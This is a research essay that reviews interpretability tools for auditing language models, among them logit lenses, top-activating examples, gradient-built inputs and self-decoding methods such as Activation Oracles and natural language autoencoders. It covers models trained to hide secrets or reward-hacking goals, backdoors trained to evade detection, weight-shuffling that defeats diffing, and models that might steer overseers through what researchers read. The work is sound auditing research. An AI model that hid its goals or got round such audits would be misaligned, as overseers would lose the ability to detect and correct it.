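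Asking for the word directly never worked. With adversarial prompts, the researchers got it at least once in ten attempts from 17.5% of the models. The logit lens at layer 32 ranked the word first at least once in ten replies for 35% of the models, and among the top five for 75%. However, a second language model given only the hints guessed the word for 95% of the models. The experiment also breaks the rule against sampling, because the researchers averaged the lens's output over replies the models had written.

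Their larger study that October, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), comes much closer to internals-only work because its lens readings come from tokens before the reply. In the Taboo models, these were the markers that open the model's turn. Attention doesn't reach later tokens, so the reply can't have affected those activations. The study also added two other kinds of secret. One model behaved as if it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it, and another followed an instruction hidden in the prompt in an encoded form. A small "auditor" model then tried to guess each secret, with or without the top tokens from the logit lens.

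| Secret and type of prompt | Auditor sees prompt and reply | Auditor also sees logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo word, ordinary prompts | 42.1% | 84.0% |
| Taboo word, direct demands | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| User's gender, ordinary prompts | 51.8% | 68.2% |
| User's gender, direct demands | 50.5% | 66.2% |
| Hidden instruction, ordinary prompts | 23.7% | 18.5% |
| Hidden instruction, direct demands | 13.4% | 21.4% |

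(For hidden instructions the figures are similarity scores for the auditor's best guess out of five, not success rates.)

The auditor reached 84% with the help of a sampled reply full of hints. The lens clearly contributed too, because readings from the original Gemma, which had no secret, lowered the auditor's success to 19.4%. When someone demanded the Taboo word outright, the model could refuse without representing the word, which left little for the lens to find. The results for gender under direct demands are the best guide to an internals-only study. The auditor did no better than chance with those replies alone, so nearly all of the 16-point gain must come from readings that the rule allows.

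Cywiński and colleagues did much better when they wrote the start of the model's reply themselves. One such opening ended "The gender I've concluded for you is:", and with this kind of prompt the auditor was right about the gender 95% of the time. They sampled the rest of the reply, but the answer is a single word, so the logits at the colon would very probably have shown it. If so, the best method for this secret needs only a human-written sentence with its last word missing, and no lens or sampling. Writing the start of the reply also worked well for hidden instructions, which take several tokens to spell out, but with it the auditor got the Taboo word only 4.3% of the time.

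These results depend heavily on how researchers trained the models. In an earlier draft of the October study, the training data contained no unrelated conversations, and the secret affected the activations so strongly that methods based on internals looked unrealistically good on Taboo. The final version used ten times as much unrelated material as material about the secret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues more generally that how readable such test models are depends strongly on the training method. The sampled reply isn't essential, however. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) recovers the same kinds of secrets using only activations from a generic prompt at test time, though with retrieval instead of the logit lens.

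In a more worrying case, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens on a model that an earlier team had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score AI replies, and to conceal this aim. They read the lens where the reply would begin, on harmless prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the top 25 tokens, but never did in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word. This is the strongest argument here for allowing lenses in an internals-only study, because the inputs were ordinary and the readings came before any sampled text.

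But some hidden behaviours can leave almost no trace on ordinary inputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues built models with backdoors, behaviours that only a hidden trigger switches on, and compared them with the original model on text without the trigger. Comparing output probabilities detected the backdoors well at first. When the researchers added a training penalty for behaving differently from the original on clean text, both this comparison and a comparison of activations mostly missed the backdoors. A fixed list of inputs is vulnerable to this problem because researchers must choose it before they know anything about the trigger.

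### What to record

Researchers who accept that predictions are output can still decide how much of that output to keep. It might seem that logits give away much less than activations. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested this on models that take both images and text. They showed each model a computer-generated scene of three to ten coloured objects and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether the scene contained a blue sphere. Then they trained probes to work out other facts about the scene from the logits behind that one word. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B:

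| What the probe reads | Colour of the object asked about (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 2.00 |
| Logits of "yes" and "no" | 14% | 1.78 |
| 30 to 40 logits | 84% | 1.51 |
| Roughly 500 to 600 logits | 85% | 0.84 |
| Only the 20 highest logits for each question | 37–48% | 1.55–1.67 |
| "Yes" and "no" at every layer, through the tuned lens | 62% | 1.13 |
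| Activations at the best layer | 85% | 0.60 |

The question sometimes named the colour, but the probes also did well on properties it didn't mention. They recovered the colour about as accurately from a few dozen logits as from the activations, so releasing logits while withholding activations would be a weak restriction. The recovered facts were about an image the researchers had supplied. The experiment therefore shows how much information the logits for a single word can carry, but not that a model uses them to send anything.

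Recording only the top tokens stores far less data than recording the full logits, but a person can read those tokens as words, and they are enough to reconstruct text by greedy decoding. Full logits contain much more information but may still be safer if they go straight into a probe and nobody looks at them. The risk of influencing a human reader seems to depend less on the amount of information than on whether the person sees it as language.

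Another option is to keep only the loss on a given text, which measures how badly the model predicted it:

loss = average of −log p(actual next token)

The loss on a text is a single number, and it can't introduce a word that the researchers didn't write. But a lower loss on "The Colosseum is in the city of Rome" than on the same sentence with "Paris" is in effect the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Loss is therefore a natural way to score continuations written by people, and for most other purposes it seems a better default than a list of top tokens.

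Predictions can be recovered even if a lab doesn't record them. Anyone who has the final activations and the matrix W can recompute the logits exactly. Someone who has a middle layer's activations at every position, along with the rest of the model's weights, can also get the logits by finishing the forward pass. To withhold the predictions, a lab would have to save only earlier activations and keep the weights away from the people who analyse them. Even then, a ready-made J-lens would turn many of those activations back into words.

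Researchers can even avoid running the suspect model at all. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the weights of their backdoored models with those of the original, then translated the differences into tokens with a refined J-lens fitted on the original. A token naming the backdoor was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, and penalising the models for leaving traces on clean text made little difference. The method needs a trusted earlier version of the model, and the researchers already knew which word to look for. Someone who expects the comparison can defeat it by shuffling the order of the model's hidden units, which changes the weights without changing what the model does.

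## Can the examples used to explain a feature carry a message?

Top-activating examples, the usual evidence for what a feature represents, are passages that people wrote, whereas a logit lens shows words that the model produced. But the model's activations still determine which few passages a researcher reads out of a collection that may run to hundreds of millions of words.

### How researchers pick the examples

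A researcher cuts a large body of text, called a corpus, into passages. The model processes each passage once while a program records how active the feature is at every token. A passage's score is the feature's highest activation in it. The program sorts the passages by score and displays the top ten or twenty, often trimmed to a few words on either side of the token with the highest activation.

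The researcher looks for what the passages have in common. *DECODE* (2026) gives two easy cases. A feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" probably represents mathematics, and one that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" probably represents spelling mistakes. Many research groups now have another AI read the passages and write the label, but the program still selects the passages in the same way.

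All of this fits the rules of an internals-only study, as long as the researchers choose the corpus in advance.

### What a selection can express

Unlike text a model writes freely, the examples for a feature can only contain sentences already in the corpus, so a model can't use them to reply to a question or join half of one passage to half of another. If the display shows only twenty tokens of each passage, there is also little room for an argument.

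On the other hand, a big web corpus contains almost every kind of text, including essays arguing that AI is harmless and instructions for running software. If a feature were most active on such essays, a researcher studying it would see twenty of them without having asked for any.

A false label seems a more realistic danger than a persuasive passage. A feature might be moderately active whenever a text describes someone hiding their plans, but extremely active on descriptions of chess openings. Its top twenty examples would all be about chess, so even if no individual passage was misleading, the researcher would label the feature "chess" and nobody would look at it again.

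The way the model computes the scores also limits what it could express. It processes each passage separately, so it computes each activation without any information about the other passages or how this one will rank. It can therefore deliberately place passage A above passage B only by following a general rule, such as making the feature more active on texts like A. Such a rule can convey a topic, but hardly a series of steps. The number of possible sets of twenty passages is enormous, but a model could deliberately produce very few of them.

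Sparse autoencoders make it even harder for a model to send a message through a feature's examples. Researchers usually train the autoencoder after the model's weights are final, so the model would have to predict which directions the autoencoder will learn. Neurons lack this protection because they are part of the model itself.

### The BERT illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that top examples can mislead badly even when nobody intends it. They studied BERT, an early Google language model that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked up the sentences on which it was highest.

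The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly formed a different pattern in each of three datasets, and each pattern looked convincing by itself. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences included "What's the meaning of Johnny Cash's song 'King of the Hill'?", and the neuron seemed to represent questions about songs. When the researchers ran the same unchanged model on sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences opened with dates and described events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

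To see how common this was, pairs of annotators examined lists of ten sentences without knowing whether each list came from a neuron, a random direction in BERT's activation space or a random draw of sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists for neurons and 27 of 33 for random directions, but in only 4 of 29 random draws. Across four corpora, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

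The result for random directions is the most telling one, because nobody, including the model, had any reason to give those directions a meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes:

- Each corpus occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences that lie furthest in a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus.
- BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten furthest sentences in any direction are often neighbours, so they share a theme whether or not the direction represents it.
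- People are quick to see patterns. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6.

Some of the meanings were real. The researchers also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. For about 1.6% of the neuron-word pairs they tested, the trend was the same in all four corpora, far more than chance would produce. But they expected such consistent trends to be hard to identify from top sentences alone.

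### What later work has found

BERT is old and small, and researchers now mostly interpret sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token are less prone to the illusion. As a safeguard, it draws each set of top examples from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied public corpus. This check is sensible, but it can't rule out another meaning in a kind of text that the Pile doesn't contain.

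In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, automatic scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A network with random weights has no concepts and contains no message, so the interpretable patterns must come from regularities in the text and in the way the method sorts it.

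van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, looked at how stable such scores are. In the usual procedure, one AI writes an explanation of a feature from examples, and a second AI tests how well the explanation predicts where the feature is active. Under three of four scoring methods, the ten features that scored best with one random draw of examples overlapped with the best ten from another draw about as much as chance would predict, or less. Switching between the Pile and C4, another general web corpus, was just as disruptive for at least one of the methods. The explanations themselves stayed similar by the researchers' measures, so this isn't quite the BERT illusion again, unless those measures are too coarse to register a change in meaning. It does mean that a researcher who studies only the "clearest" features is partly picking them by lottery.

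Top examples also can't show which texts fail to activate a feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts resembling each feature's examples, then counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't seem to be the reason. In a sample of the new texts that failed to activate their feature, people rated 79% as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

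One known cause is harmless. Sparse autoencoders use few entries at once, so a "mathematics" feature may switch off whenever a narrower "algebra" feature is active. Still, a researcher using a "harmful request" feature as an alarm could miss many harmful requests. An internals-only study can't run this test as Tian and colleagues did, because they wrote the new inputs after seeing the first results. The closest substitute is to prepare several texts on each important concept in advance and hope that the features match them.

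### Selection on purpose

Random directions and untrained networks can produce all the patterns described so far, so a misleading list of examples is very weak evidence that a model is trying to mislead anyone.

People can arrange for these examples to carry a message. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) describes retraining an image model so that the pictures which most activate a neuron suggest the wrong interpretation. This required access to the weights and deliberate optimisation for the deception. None of the studies above reports a language model that arranged its own top examples without being trained to, but none of them tested for this, so the lack of reports tells us little about whether it happens.

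A search for deliberate selection would need to distinguish it from ordinary oddities. In the Quora corpus, one question about the word "lolos" in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten sentences for 56 neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentence lies unusually far from all the others in BERT's activation space, so it ranks near the extreme in many directions. The most distant 1% of the Quora sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations. Without this explanation, someone looking for hidden messages might take the repeated sentence as a sign that the model was deliberately selecting it.

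A better test might compare the suspect model with an older, trusted one on the same corpus. If a feature in each model responds to the same concept, but the suspect model's top examples also include passages about how safe AI is, that would deserve attention. But the models could differ for innocent reasons, and matching features between models is difficult. The suspicion would be stronger if the developers had ever used top examples as a training signal.

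### Building an image from gradients

Researchers can construct an input that activates a feature as strongly as possible, instead of searching a corpus for one. The technique began with image models, and its best-known account is *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and two colleagues.

The program starts with an image of random noise. It runs the model, notes the activation f of the chosen neuron, and uses a backward pass to compute how f would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Then it changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises f:

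new image = old image + step size · ∂f/∂(image)

It repeats this many times while the weights stay fixed. No photographer or artist supplied any part of the picture. A person chose the neuron, the starting noise and the step size, and the network's sensitivities determined everything else about the picture.

Without constraints, the procedure mostly produces noise with fine repeating patterns. The network responds strongly to these images, but people see almost nothing in them. Researchers therefore blur the image between steps, or shift and rotate it slightly so that only robust patterns survive. Adding a second model that has learned what photographs look like produces the most realistic pictures, but it may then be unclear which parts of the picture came from which model.

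A single built image can also mislead without carrying a message. One neuron's image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several deliberately varied images, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur.

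Later, *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) raised more serious doubts. It showed that people can rig a network so that its built images show whatever they like. In ordinary networks, it found that built images pass through largely different units from natural images, so they may reveal little about how a network handles real photographs. It also proved that the method is reliable only for someone who already knows a lot about the network, which makes it a poor fit for a model that people find hard to understand and don't trust. Daniel Filan, reviewing evhub's post on microscope AI, similarly took the bizarre images that come out of a wide enough search as a sign that people don't really understand what the neurons represent.

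### Building a text from gradients

A program can make a pixel 1% brighter, but it can't make the word "Rome" 1% more like "Paris". *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) gets around this by adjusting the vector that stands for a word in the model's input, though such a vector need not correspond to any actual word. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, instead swap whole tokens, using a method adapted from attacks that make chatbots ignore their safety training. It works like this:

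1. Start with eight prompts of twelve random tokens each.
2. For each prompt, run a backward pass to estimate how much the result would improve if any other token in the vocabulary stood at each position.
3. Keep the 512 most promising tokens per position, and make 32 variants of each prompt by changing one token at a time.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants, keep the best ones, and go back to step 2.

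After 300 rounds, the model has processed roughly 77,000 texts. Nearly all of them depended on the results of earlier ones, so the method's input is far from fixed.

If activation is the only goal, the result is usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore score each text t by

score(t) = f(t) − λ · loss(t)

where f(t) is the feature's activation and the loss is high for text that a language model finds hard to predict. Each of the eight prompts has its own λ, so the researcher gets a range from strong but unreadable to weaker but fluent. For a neuron in the open model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases introducing an example, one of the fluent results was "Cookies are for your domain or path. ex. if". A person could easily have written that, but nobody did.

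Thompson and colleagues measured fluency with Pythia-12B, the same model they were studying. The studied model therefore influences the text in two ways, since its activations favor certain content and its predictions favor wording to which it assigns high probability. The larger λ is, the closer the result comes to text the model would generate if sampled. A different model can score fluency instead if it uses the same tokens, and they found that larger models gave more understandable results.

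Some newer methods do sample from the studied model. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) first extends short prompts with tokens sampled from the model's predictions, and later takes about half of its replacement tokens from the same source. It reached a higher activation than plain gradient-guided swaps on 70.4% of 486 features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. But it changes several things at once, so the sampling may not explain the gain, and an older method that relies on the model's predictions alone did slightly worse than the gradient swaps. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) has another language model propose rewrites, so the studied model doesn't supply the words, but its results still influence the inputs it is given next.

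Fluency may not be worth this trouble. Cardoso and colleagues asked people to rate built texts, and adding a fluency penalty to the gradient method made no real difference to how well the raters could recognise the feature. Texts with very high activations were mostly understandable, whether or not they were gibberish. Optimisers also find shortcuts that fluency scoring is supposed to discourage. In one test by Graham and colleagues, a program had to edit a story about a politician so that experts would call his healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". It replaced a sentence about his research with a jumble of words that included "shingles", "fever" and "headache", because a rash is also a skin complaint.

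A study that gave up built inputs would mainly lose the ability to find things that no corpus contains. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018), an early attempt at building inputs, notes that a neuron may seem to have learned grammar only because the corpus has no ungrammatical sentences. The texts built for the Pythia neuron included the misspelling "exmaple" and odd combinations of several example phrases, which researchers would have to search a very large corpus to find. A hidden trigger is a more important case of the same problem, but Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that current methods for building inputs struggle to find planted triggers.

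An internals-only study seems to lose little by banning inputs built to activate a feature and using ordinary text instead. Thompson and colleagues compared texts built to activate random directions in Pythia's activation space with texts found by searching 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they allowed only reasonably fluent text, the search did slightly better. Sharkey and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that natural examples help people more than built ones.

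### Keeping the examples clean

Corpus examples are safer than built ones, and the most useful way to make them safer still is to sample from the full range of activations instead of showing only the highest. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 passages. If the researcher reads only the top twenty, they will always be the same twenty. If the researcher instead sorts the passages by activation, divides them into five bands of 2,000, and draws four at random from each, any one passage has a 0.2% chance of appearing. The model's activations still determine which band a passage falls into, but the model can no longer use them to ensure that the researcher reads a particular passage.

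Examples from the whole range also produce better explanations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), explanations based on random or banded examples scored significantly higher than those based on top examples. The imaginary chess feature would be much easier to catch this way, since most of the bands would contain no chess. But weaker examples are often muddled. The Pythia neuron responded to example phrases above an activation of about 5, and to many unrelated things below it. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that scores vary between random draws, so researchers should repeat the draw before trusting the results.

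As a second safeguard, researchers can mix lists of randomly drawn passages in with the real ones without telling the reader which is which, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. A reader who finds a clear theme in the random lists is probably too quick to see themes. Lists for random directions are a harder test, because they contain real patterns that mean very little. The main drawback is the extra reading time, since every control list takes as long to read as a real one.

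Vetting the corpus takes more work. If researchers shouldn't read essays about the harmlessness of AI, someone can remove them beforehand. But the corpus that Thompson and colleagues searched for the Pythia neuron had 500 million tokens, perhaps 375 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 25,000 hours to read it. Tian and colleagues used only 2 million tokens, which would take around 100 hours to read, but that left many features with too few examples. Of 10,000 features from one large dictionary, only 2,061 passed their filters, one of which required at least 15 examples in the corpus. A keyword filter or a trusted AI could do most of the vetting, though each would miss some passages.

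Vetting the corpus can also recreate the BERT illusion, in which neuron 221 seemed to represent historical events because the corpus was narrow. A corpus of only harmless encyclopedia articles is narrow too. It would also contain few passages about manipulation or escape, so the features that matter most for safety would have little to activate on. A reasonable compromise is to keep the corpus broad but trim passages on sensitive topics to a few words, which is usually enough to recognise a theme but too little for an argument.

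The ban on inputs that contain the studied model's own text covers the corpus too. Without it, the model could write the passages as well as rank them, and a researcher might read its writing without realising it. Recent web text is risky because people post chatbot replies online, often without saying so. The simplest protection is to use only text collected before the model existed. Such a corpus lacks recent events and any conversations with the model, which may be the material that activates its most worrying features.

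## Which methods make the studied model write after all?

Lenses produce lists of single words, and top-activating examples leave the reader to guess a theme. To get full sentences instead, several groups since 2024 have put activations back into a language model and had it describe what they represent. They usually use the studied model or a copy of it, because it already works with activations of this kind. These self-decoding methods are easy to use and their output is easy to read, but they all produce text by sampling.

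### An activation in place of a word

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a general recipe:

1. Run the studied model on a text, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", and save one layer's activation at the last token.
2. If a different model will do the writing, convert the activation into a form that fits it.
3. Start running the writing model on a second prompt, which contains a placeholder such as "x".
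4. At a chosen layer, overwrite the placeholder's activation with the saved one and let the model continue.

For Diana, the second prompt listed a few names with short descriptions and ended in "x", so the natural continuation was a description of whatever "x" stood for. The open chat model Vicuna 13B, with its weights unchanged, did both the reading and the writing. With its own activation from layer 1 or 2 in place of "x", it wrote "Country in the United Kingdom", which fits only the word "Wales". From layer 4 it described a title held by queens, and from layer 6 it described Diana herself, with the years 1961–1997. The years might have been in the activation, or Vicuna might have supplied them after recognising the name. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the computation after the patch can add information, so the method can't show where the years came from.

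Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed nearly the same method independently, mainly on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Their prompt asks the model to summarise a message, but has five placeholders where the message should be. A program overwrites the placeholders with the activation at layer 3, and the same model writes the summary token by token. They noticed that it often kept going after it had run out of things to report. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps only "Mount Everest" came from the activation. To check, they compute for each token

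relevance = p(token | prompt, text so far, activation) − p(token | prompt, text so far)

A score near zero means that the model would have written the word anyway, given the words before it. The score is therefore good for filtering out padding. It is less useful for a word that the activation triggered but that depends on the model's knowledge of the subject.

Both methods break the ban on sampling, because the unmodified studied model writes free text. But some versions need only one word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used a prompt in which each token is repeated after an arrow, as in "cat → cat", and looked only at the next token after the placeholder. From layer 10 upwards, this method predicted the model's final output better than the logit lens or the tuned lens. In one test by Chen and colleagues, the model had to choose between two possible states of an object in a text game.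 A researcher could read either result from the logits of a single pass.

An internals-only study could allow such one-word versions if the researchers write the second prompt in advance. The definition of a fixed input leaves this case open, because the second run takes in an activation from the first. The word would still be the studied model's answer to a question, so all the reasons for distrusting such answers would apply.

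### A copy that answers questions

These methods are brittle because a model isn't trained to read its own middle-layer activations in place of words. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) therefore trains a copy of the model to do it. The training required activations paired with facts about them, and OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of the text for these pairs. For example, it wrote an instruction to imagine being a pirate, a user's question ("What color is the sky?"), and a reply in character. It also wrote questions and answers about the instruction, such as that the assistant will speak like a pirate.

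They then ran the studied model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on this text and saved its activations at layer 15. Often they kept only the activations from the user's question, so that the copy couldn't read the instruction. They inserted these activations at the bottom of the copy, followed by one of o1's questions, and trained the copy to give o1's answer. After training on 16,732 such items, the copy can write answers to researchers' own questions.

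Pan and colleagues had o1 write the replies because it followed the instructions better. So a lab could train the whole decoder without sampling from the studied model, and would break the ban only when it asked the decoder for a written answer.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used the same idea with about a million training examples. They added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task in which the oracle must produce up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after an activation. The oracle's prompt has a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, followed by the researcher's question. Early in the oracle's layers, a program adds the activation v to what is already at the placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

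h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Training an Activation Oracle leaves the original model's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, called a LoRA adapter, so the oracle is mostly the model it started from. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training took ten hours on one graphics processor.

That starting model need not be the studied model. For the Taboo models, which hide a secret word, Karvonen and colleagues made an oracle from ordinary Gemma, a related model that had never learned to hide the word. They gave the oracle the Taboo models' activations without any further training, and its written answers named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

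### Natural language autoencoders

An Activation Oracle needs training questions with known answers, and its users have to think of the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, describes a method that avoids both requirements, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an NLA uses an English description in place of the learned dictionary.

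An NLA consists of two models, a verbaliser V and a reconstructor R, and both start as copies of the studied model. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(h)

If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text alone, the text must contain much of the information in it.

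The verbaliser is a full-sized copy of the studied model. It receives a prompt to act as a researcher investigating activation vectors and explain one activation, which takes the place of a word in the prompt. It then writes up to about 500 tokens by ordinary sampling. The reconstructor is a copy without the output step or any layers above the one the activation came from, so it can't write text. In Anthropic's main experiments, that layer was two-thirds of the way up. The reconstructor reads the explanation inside a short fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an added constant turns its last activation into an estimate of h. The map is necessary because a model that has just read a description is in a different state from one that has read the original text.

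Training straight from the copies didn't work. The verbaliser had never met a middle-layer activation in the place of a word, and it wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both halves a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five things a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. They measure the result as

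variance explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means it reproduces every activation exactly. The warm start usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4.

The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each, and explanations that lead to smaller errors earn higher rewards. The reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression, and a penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its earlier way of writing. The finished NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising this fraction from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 graphics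 processors.

The explanations helped researchers trace a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In a transcript that ended in Russian, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the reply did and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The team later found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. It is hard to think of a question for an Activation Oracle that would have led to these examples. But the investigation began with strange replies that the model had written, which researchers could not have seen in an internals-only study.

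At 500 tokens per activation, the ten tokens of the Colosseum sentence would produce about 5,000 tokens of prose from a single layer.

### Does a retrained copy count as the studied model?

Read literally, a ban on sampling from the studied model's weights forbids Patchscopes and SelfIE. It also has to cover the other methods by default, even though they use copies whose weights have been changed by training. If a retrained copy counted as a new model, a lab could briefly fine-tune a dangerous model on poetry and then chat with it freely.

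There are also practical reasons to include verbalisers. Writing a 500-token explanation restores the long chains of computation that a single forward pass lacks. The verbaliser's prompt also reveals that activations are being investigated, which is one of the things a model would need to know to interfere with the investigation. After much training, the prompt may be little more than a signal to start writing, but a cautious lab could use a more neutral one.

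An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows that a copy can keep much of what the original learned. They built an NLA from a model that exploits biases in reply-scoring systems. The model had learned about these biases from invented documents describing a fictional study from Oxford. The NLA's own training data contained none of these documents, but the verbaliser still wrote about such biases when it received activations from ordinary prompts, including a request for an omelette recipe, and it sometimes named the Oxford study. This is very useful to an auditor, but it also means that the knowledge survived the retraining. A hidden goal might survive it too, though the experiment didn't test that.

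The case for an exception rests on what the retraining rewards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that verbalisers "may report honestly even if the target model would have been dishonest", because training pushes them to describe the activation as fully as possible. NLA training scores the text by how well half a network can rebuild the activation vector from it, whereas chat training scores text by readers' approval. In Byrnes's terms, NLA training incentivises informative text but not persuasive text. The verbaliser also receives one activation instead of a whole conversation, so it has less material for working out its situation or drawing its own conclusions.

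This argument seems right for the main content of an activation but much weaker for small parts of it. Even a good NLA leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Suppose that an intention to deceive accounts for 1% of the variance in some activation. Leaving it out of the explanation would raise the error only slightly, so the reward would hardly change. Adding a reassuring sentence would not lower the reward if the reconstructor had learned to ignore such sentences. The 1% is invented, but the words found with the J-lens also take up only a small part of an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer their suggestion only as a possibility, and also find that details in the explanations are often wrong.

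The argument doesn't support Patchscopes or SelfIE, which involve no retraining. It supports LatentQA and Activation Oracles only indirectly. Their training rewards correct answers about pirates and film reviews, and the argument assumes that this habit carries over to questions about whether the model is planning to deceive anyone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an oracle can use a direct question to guess the answer, a cue that a verbaliser doesn't get.

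A lab that adopts the ban should therefore count all self-decoding as sampling. If it wants to make an exception, NLAs are the strongest candidate. It could also use parts of these tools without sampling. An Activation Oracle can answer a yes-or-no question through the logits of "yes" and "no". Reconstructors are more interesting, because people could write several descriptions of an activation and have a program check which one lets the reconstructor rebuild it best. Another model writes all the summaries for the warm start, so a lab could train a rough reconstructor without the studied model's weights generating any text. This method could only test descriptions that someone had already thought of, and a reconstructor trained with the warm start alone would probably miss fine distinctions.

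### Whose knowledge is in the words?

An explanation can draw on the text that the studied model read, on what the studied model knows, or on what the decoder knows. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate these sources. Earlier researchers had given decoders activations from a text that mentions a country, for example, and asked which currency the country uses. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues instead gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the plain text and the question, without activations. It answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as LatentQA's method with activations, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. With another open model, Ministral, plain text did better than both methods.

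So a decoder can pass such a test by recognising the country and recalling its currency. In another experiment, the decoder had information that the studied model lacked, and it tended to make up answers from that information. Such an explanation would reflect the decoder's own knowledge, so an auditor would learn nothing from it about the studied model.

When the verbaliser is a copy of the studied model, this confusion does less harm to factual questions, because the two models contain mostly the same facts. But it makes the verbaliser's mention of the Oxford study harder to interpret. The activation may have represented the study, or it may have represented only reward biases, and the study's name may have come from the verbaliser's own weights. Either way, the auditor has learned something true about the studied model's training. The NLA's explanations get their format from another model,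 Opus 4.5, and keep the short paragraphs and bold headings of its summaries.

### Letting another model do the writing

If the danger lies in the studied model's weights, a trusted model can write the explanations instead, but they may be less accurate. Defenders of self-decoding appeal to privileged access, the hypothesis that a model can get information about its own computation that an outside observer can't reliably recover.

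In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models had a clear advantage in explaining their own internals. They trained several models to describe sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B and had an AI judge compare the descriptions with existing labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of the same size, scored 70.3. The gap was much larger for whole activations, where Llama scored 49.7 on a different measure and Qwen scored 21.1. The larger Llama-3.1-70B reached only 33.8 on whole activations, even after the researchers had trained a conversion between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

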